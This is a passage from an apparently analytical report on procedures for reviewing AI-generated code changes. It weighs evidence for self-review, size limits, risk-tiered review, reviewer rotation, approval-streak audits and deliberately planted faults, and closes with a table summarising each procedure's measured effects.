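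Developers chose from practices they had encountered, so common practices had an advantage. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives about 66% for self-review, 61% for size limits and 83% for training. Training may be more useful than its low position suggests, or perhaps only the teams most likely to benefit tried it. Developers were judging whether a practice helped with the burden of review, not whether it caught more faults.

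Self-review and named responsibility both require the person who submits a change to answer for it. In the same survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain a change more often than before AI tools, and 26% said less often. Requiring authors to explain their changes is similar to the procedure Sankaranarayanan tested, so there is some reason to expect it to improve understanding. But it doesn't replace an independent reviewer, who is more likely to notice a mistake in the request itself.

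Smaller changes should be easier to check, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding that developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. But splitting a large change doesn't always make it simpler. If one half of an application sends data in a format that the other half no longer accepts, a reviewer who sees the halves separately may approve both.

Risk-tiered review means spending more time on changes that could do more harm. Suppose a team has 1,000 minutes to review 100 changes, each with a 5% chance of containing a fault, and that longer reviews find a larger share of the faults. A missed fault would waste 100 hours in each of ten changes and 2 hours in each of the other 90.

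| Review policy | Faults found on average | Hours saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes each, finding 30% of faults | 1.5 | 18 |
| 55 minutes on each high-risk change, finding 70%, and 5 minutes on each of the others, finding 20% | 1.25 | 37 |

The tiered policy finds fewer faults but saves twice as many hours, so a team that counted only faults would wrongly conclude that the policy had made review worse. The benefit also depends on sorting changes correctly. If the team put half of the high-risk changes in the wrong tier, the policy would save about 25 hours. In the company survey, 36% of respondents said they decided how much attention to give a change by assessing its risk, but the survey didn't test how well they assessed risk.

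Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose as people reviewed more agent changes, and rotating reviewers is a proposed response. Rotation may not help much if everyone on the team regularly reviews agents' code, since they would all gain the same experience. It also sends changes to people who know less about that part of the code. Respondents to the company survey rated the opposite approach, reviewing a narrower part of the codebase, among the most helpful ways to manage their attention.

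An audit of approval streaks would flag reviewers who approve many changes in a row, but a streak is weak evidence of carelessness. If 5% of changes are wrong, a reviewer who accepts every correct change and catches 80% of wrong ones will approve 20 in a row about 44% of the time, compared with about 82% for one who catches only 20%. Rechecking a random sample of approved changes would be more informative because it would test directly for missed faults.

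A team could also plant faults and see who catches them. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, using a completion tool that occasionally gave 55 programming students a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counted down instead of up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73). This link is partly inevitable, since someone who accepts everything will accept every planted fault. Students who spent longer looking at suggestions accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones (correlation −0.26).

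Hutchison and colleagues had no comparison group without planted faults, so their study doesn't show whether planting faults makes people more careful. It might, because frequent targets with feedback improved detection in the visual-search experiments described earlier, though they also increased false alarms. A team that plants faults would need to remove them all before merging the code, and also measure how often reviewers reject correct changes.

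The table below compares what researchers measured for each procedure. "Not tested" means that the evidence here is only a proposal or developers' opinions.

| Procedure | Outcome measured | Effect | Cost in time | Tested on AI code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait, or ask for advice | Following wrong advice about meals | Fell from 64% to 48% | 30 seconds for the waiting design | No |
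| Explain code before using it | Repairing a later bug without AI | Rose from 23% to 62% of people | About 16 minutes on a 48-minute task | Yes, with novices |
| Obstacle to copying | Self-reported editing and understanding | Both higher | More attempts to submit | Yes, in a small pilot |
| Feedback on missed faults | Silent faults fixed | Rose from 28% to 51%, with no comparison group | Not measured | Yes |
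| Experience of a visible failure | Silent faults fixed | No clear overall effect, possibly a brief benefit | Not measured | Yes |
| Read the riskiest files first | Bugs found by position | More found in files read first | Little or none | No |
| Agree a structured plan | Requests made and followed, but not faults caught by developers | More requests for tests and corrections | About 10 minutes more per plan | Yes |
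| Planted faults | Wrong suggestions accepted | Effect on care not tested | Not measured | Yes, as a measure only |
| Self-review, size limits and review training | Developers' opinions | Many found them helpful | Not measured | Not tested |
| Risk tiers, named responsibility, rotation and streak audits | None | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |
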